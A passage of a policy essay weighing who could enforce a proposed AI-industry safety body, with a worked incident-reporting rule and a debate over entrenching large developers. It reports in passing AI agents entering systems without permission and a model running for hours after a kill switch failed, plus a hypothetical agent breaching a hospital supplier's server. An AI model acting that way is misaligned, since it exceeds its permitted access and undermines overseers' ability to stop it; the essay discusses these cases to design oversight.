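**Cloud providers** come closest technically to the browsers' role. Many developers rent the computers on which they train and run their models, and a provider could refuse to host a new model whose developer had not passed an audit. It could also shut down a dangerous system quickly. Its incentive would be to protect its reputation and the other customers in its data centres. But the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, develop models themselves. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. These providers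 would therefore be judging their competitors, companies they have invested in and some of their largest customers. Developers with their own data centres could ignore them, and people can run open models on their own machines.

Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the industry, could attach conditions to sales, but that would give it little control over the chips it has already sold. 李 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the White House's earlier plan for a regulator.

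**Large customers** have a more direct interest in safety because a faulty agent could damage their own systems. *United States*, by the lawyer Tam, advises companies to check their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A bank could write SAFA's rules into such a contract and withhold payment if the developer broke them. But one bank provides only a small part of a developer's revenue, and it won't want to use a worse model than its competitors. The victims are also often people other than the customer, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server.

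A government is better placed than other customers because it buys on a large scale and has a duty to people who never bought the model. If a large government bought only from developers with an accredited audit, SAFA's standards would have some force without a new law. FIDO's certificates gain value in the same way when buyers ask for them in bids.

**Insurers** make money by estimating risks correctly, so they have reason to charge careful developers less. They could require an audit before selling a policy, as a fire insurer may require sprinklers. But they have few past claims to base prices on, and one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Many insurers might prefer to exclude such losses. A very large developer could also go without insurance. Insurers would probably have more influence over the companies that use AI, which may hesitate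 to give an agent access to their systems if they have to bear any losses themselves.

**Governments** are the only candidates that can make the rules compulsory. The federal bills that would require audits and incident reports have not passed, but several states have passed their own laws. Tam notes that California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is no draft law or start date yet.

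A developer could respond by leaving a small market. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members act together and make access to their combined markets depend on testing and audits. Apple used its market power similarly to limit certificate lifetimes, but it decided alone, while these countries would have to negotiate. They might also hesitate to give up a useful product that other countries still have.

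Governments are also slow and open to lobbying. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government review of powerful models before their release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but he delayed signing after industry objections, and the final order allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

No single candidate could fill the browser makers' role, but two of them could divide the work. A cloud provider is better suited to emergencies, when a model is causing harm, because it can act within hours. A government is better suited to punishing a developer that keeps breaking the rules, because it can hold a hearing, allow an appeal and bind developers that own their data centres. An industry body could still write the detailed rules. Neither a cloud provider nor a government could do much about an open model after its release,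 so any check has to happen before then.

### One rule, from proposal to penalty

Incident reporting is a good first rule for SAFA because the need for it is clear. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and that the prime minister did not disclose this until 23 September. The Australian government later called the disclosure inadequate.

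Suppose SAFA adopts the Forum's voting rules. One class would have nine developers, and the other would have five organisations that use AI. The companies and dates below are invented.

1. **Proposal.** On 1 March 2027 a developer publishes a draft with two endorsers. It covers any case in which a model enters a system without permission or keeps running after staff try to stop it. The developer must tell SAFA and any affected organisation within 72 hours of discovering the incident. It must publish a first report within 15 days and an explanation of the cause within 60.
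2. **Vote.** Members discuss the draft for seven days and vote for seven. It needs six of the nine developers and three of the five users, and could pass on 15 March. It applies from 1 July, so that developers have time to prepare.
3. **Incident.** On 10 July an agent enters a hospital supplier's server. The developer's monitoring software reports this on 12 July. The three deadlines are 15 July, 27 July and 10 September.
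4. **Breach.** The developer tells nobody. In October an auditor compares the developer's internal records with its published reports and finds that one is missing.
5. **Penalty.** SAFA publishes the finding and gives the developer a month to reply. The developer has already missed two earlier reports, so SAFA withdraws its certification for any model released after 1 December. Cloud providers and customers whose contracts require certification refuse its next model but keep using the current one.

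The definition of an incident would be the hardest part to draft. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. If SAFA received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 11 full-time staff just to read them. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May brief that very broad definitions can make the serious cases hard to find, and it recommends voluntary sharing for near misses.

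But a definition that counted only actual harm would be too narrow. Fladgate also describes a case on 20 September 2026 in which an automatic kill switch failed and the model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Such a failure is a useful warning even if it harms no one, which is also why root programs treat small errors by CAs as incidents. The draft above therefore includes failures to stop a model.

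The separate deadlines address another FMF concern, that developers will publish unreliable reports if they have to explain the cause too soon. The 15 days also match California's ordinary limit for critical safety incidents, so one report could meet both requirements. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* adds that the state allows only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SAFA's rule would need an exception for those cases.

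The rule is weakest at the fourth step. Anyone can search the public logs for a faulty certificate, but usually only the developer and perhaps the victim can see what an agent did. Because the deadlines start when an incident is discovered, a developer that monitors its agents badly would have fewer incidents to report. SAFA would need to require adequate monitoring, and auditors would need access to the raw records, since a developer could leave an incident off its list.

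Musk has proposed that AI companies test one another's models before release. Competitors would be motivated to find faults, as Sectigo was when it noticed eMudhra's bad revocation lists. But Sectigo was looking at public files, whereas an AI developer would have to give its rivals early access to a secret product, so an independent tester seems safer.

The fifth step depends entirely on the contracts. If no cloud provider or large customer requires certification, the developer loses only some reputation and can leave SAFA. The cut-off date follows Chrome's treatment of Entrust and gives hospitals and other users time to switch, but it would not be enough if the current model were itself dangerous. Each provider should also decide independently to refuse the next model, because a joint refusal would carry antitrust risk.

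### Whether SAFA would entrench its founders

李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may find it hard to help write the standards. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC had a similar worry about the request for an antitrust waiver.

Costs and voting rules are two ways this could happen. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. Under the Forum's two-thirds rule for issuers, three founders that voted together could block any rule until SAFA had at least nine developers. A rule would need six votes with either eight or nine developers, and the other developers would have only five votes in a group of eight but six in a group of nine.

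Leaving smaller developers out of the first round would spare them the cost, but the founders would then write the rules alone. A start-up whose model later became capable enough to be covered would have to follow standards it had never voted on.

Other critics think SAFA would be too weak to restrain anybody. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies mainly to respond to public concern. Mark Zuckerberg doubts that coordination is needed at all, because he thinks developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

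The founders can point out that they first asked for a body with government oversight, which would have been an odd way to escape outside control. On 30 November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for tighter rules and cited their decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet their safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). These pauses presumably cost the companies money, which makes it more plausible that their concern is sincere.

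Their latest proposals would not all favour the leaders, either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to exceed certain capability limits until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The most advanced developers would reach such a limit first, and competitors could catch up during the pause. But an agreed ceiling carries much more antitrust risk than a minimum standard, and it would still protect the leaders from a newcomer that could otherwise overtake them.

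This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but rules can entrench large companies even if the people who write them mean well. SAFA's founders could address that risk more directly by giving small developers a vote before the rules apply to them, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and letting an independent panel hear appeals. They could also let people who do not work for a developer decide which models count as "frontier", because founders who kept that power could choose which of their competitors had to pay for an audit.
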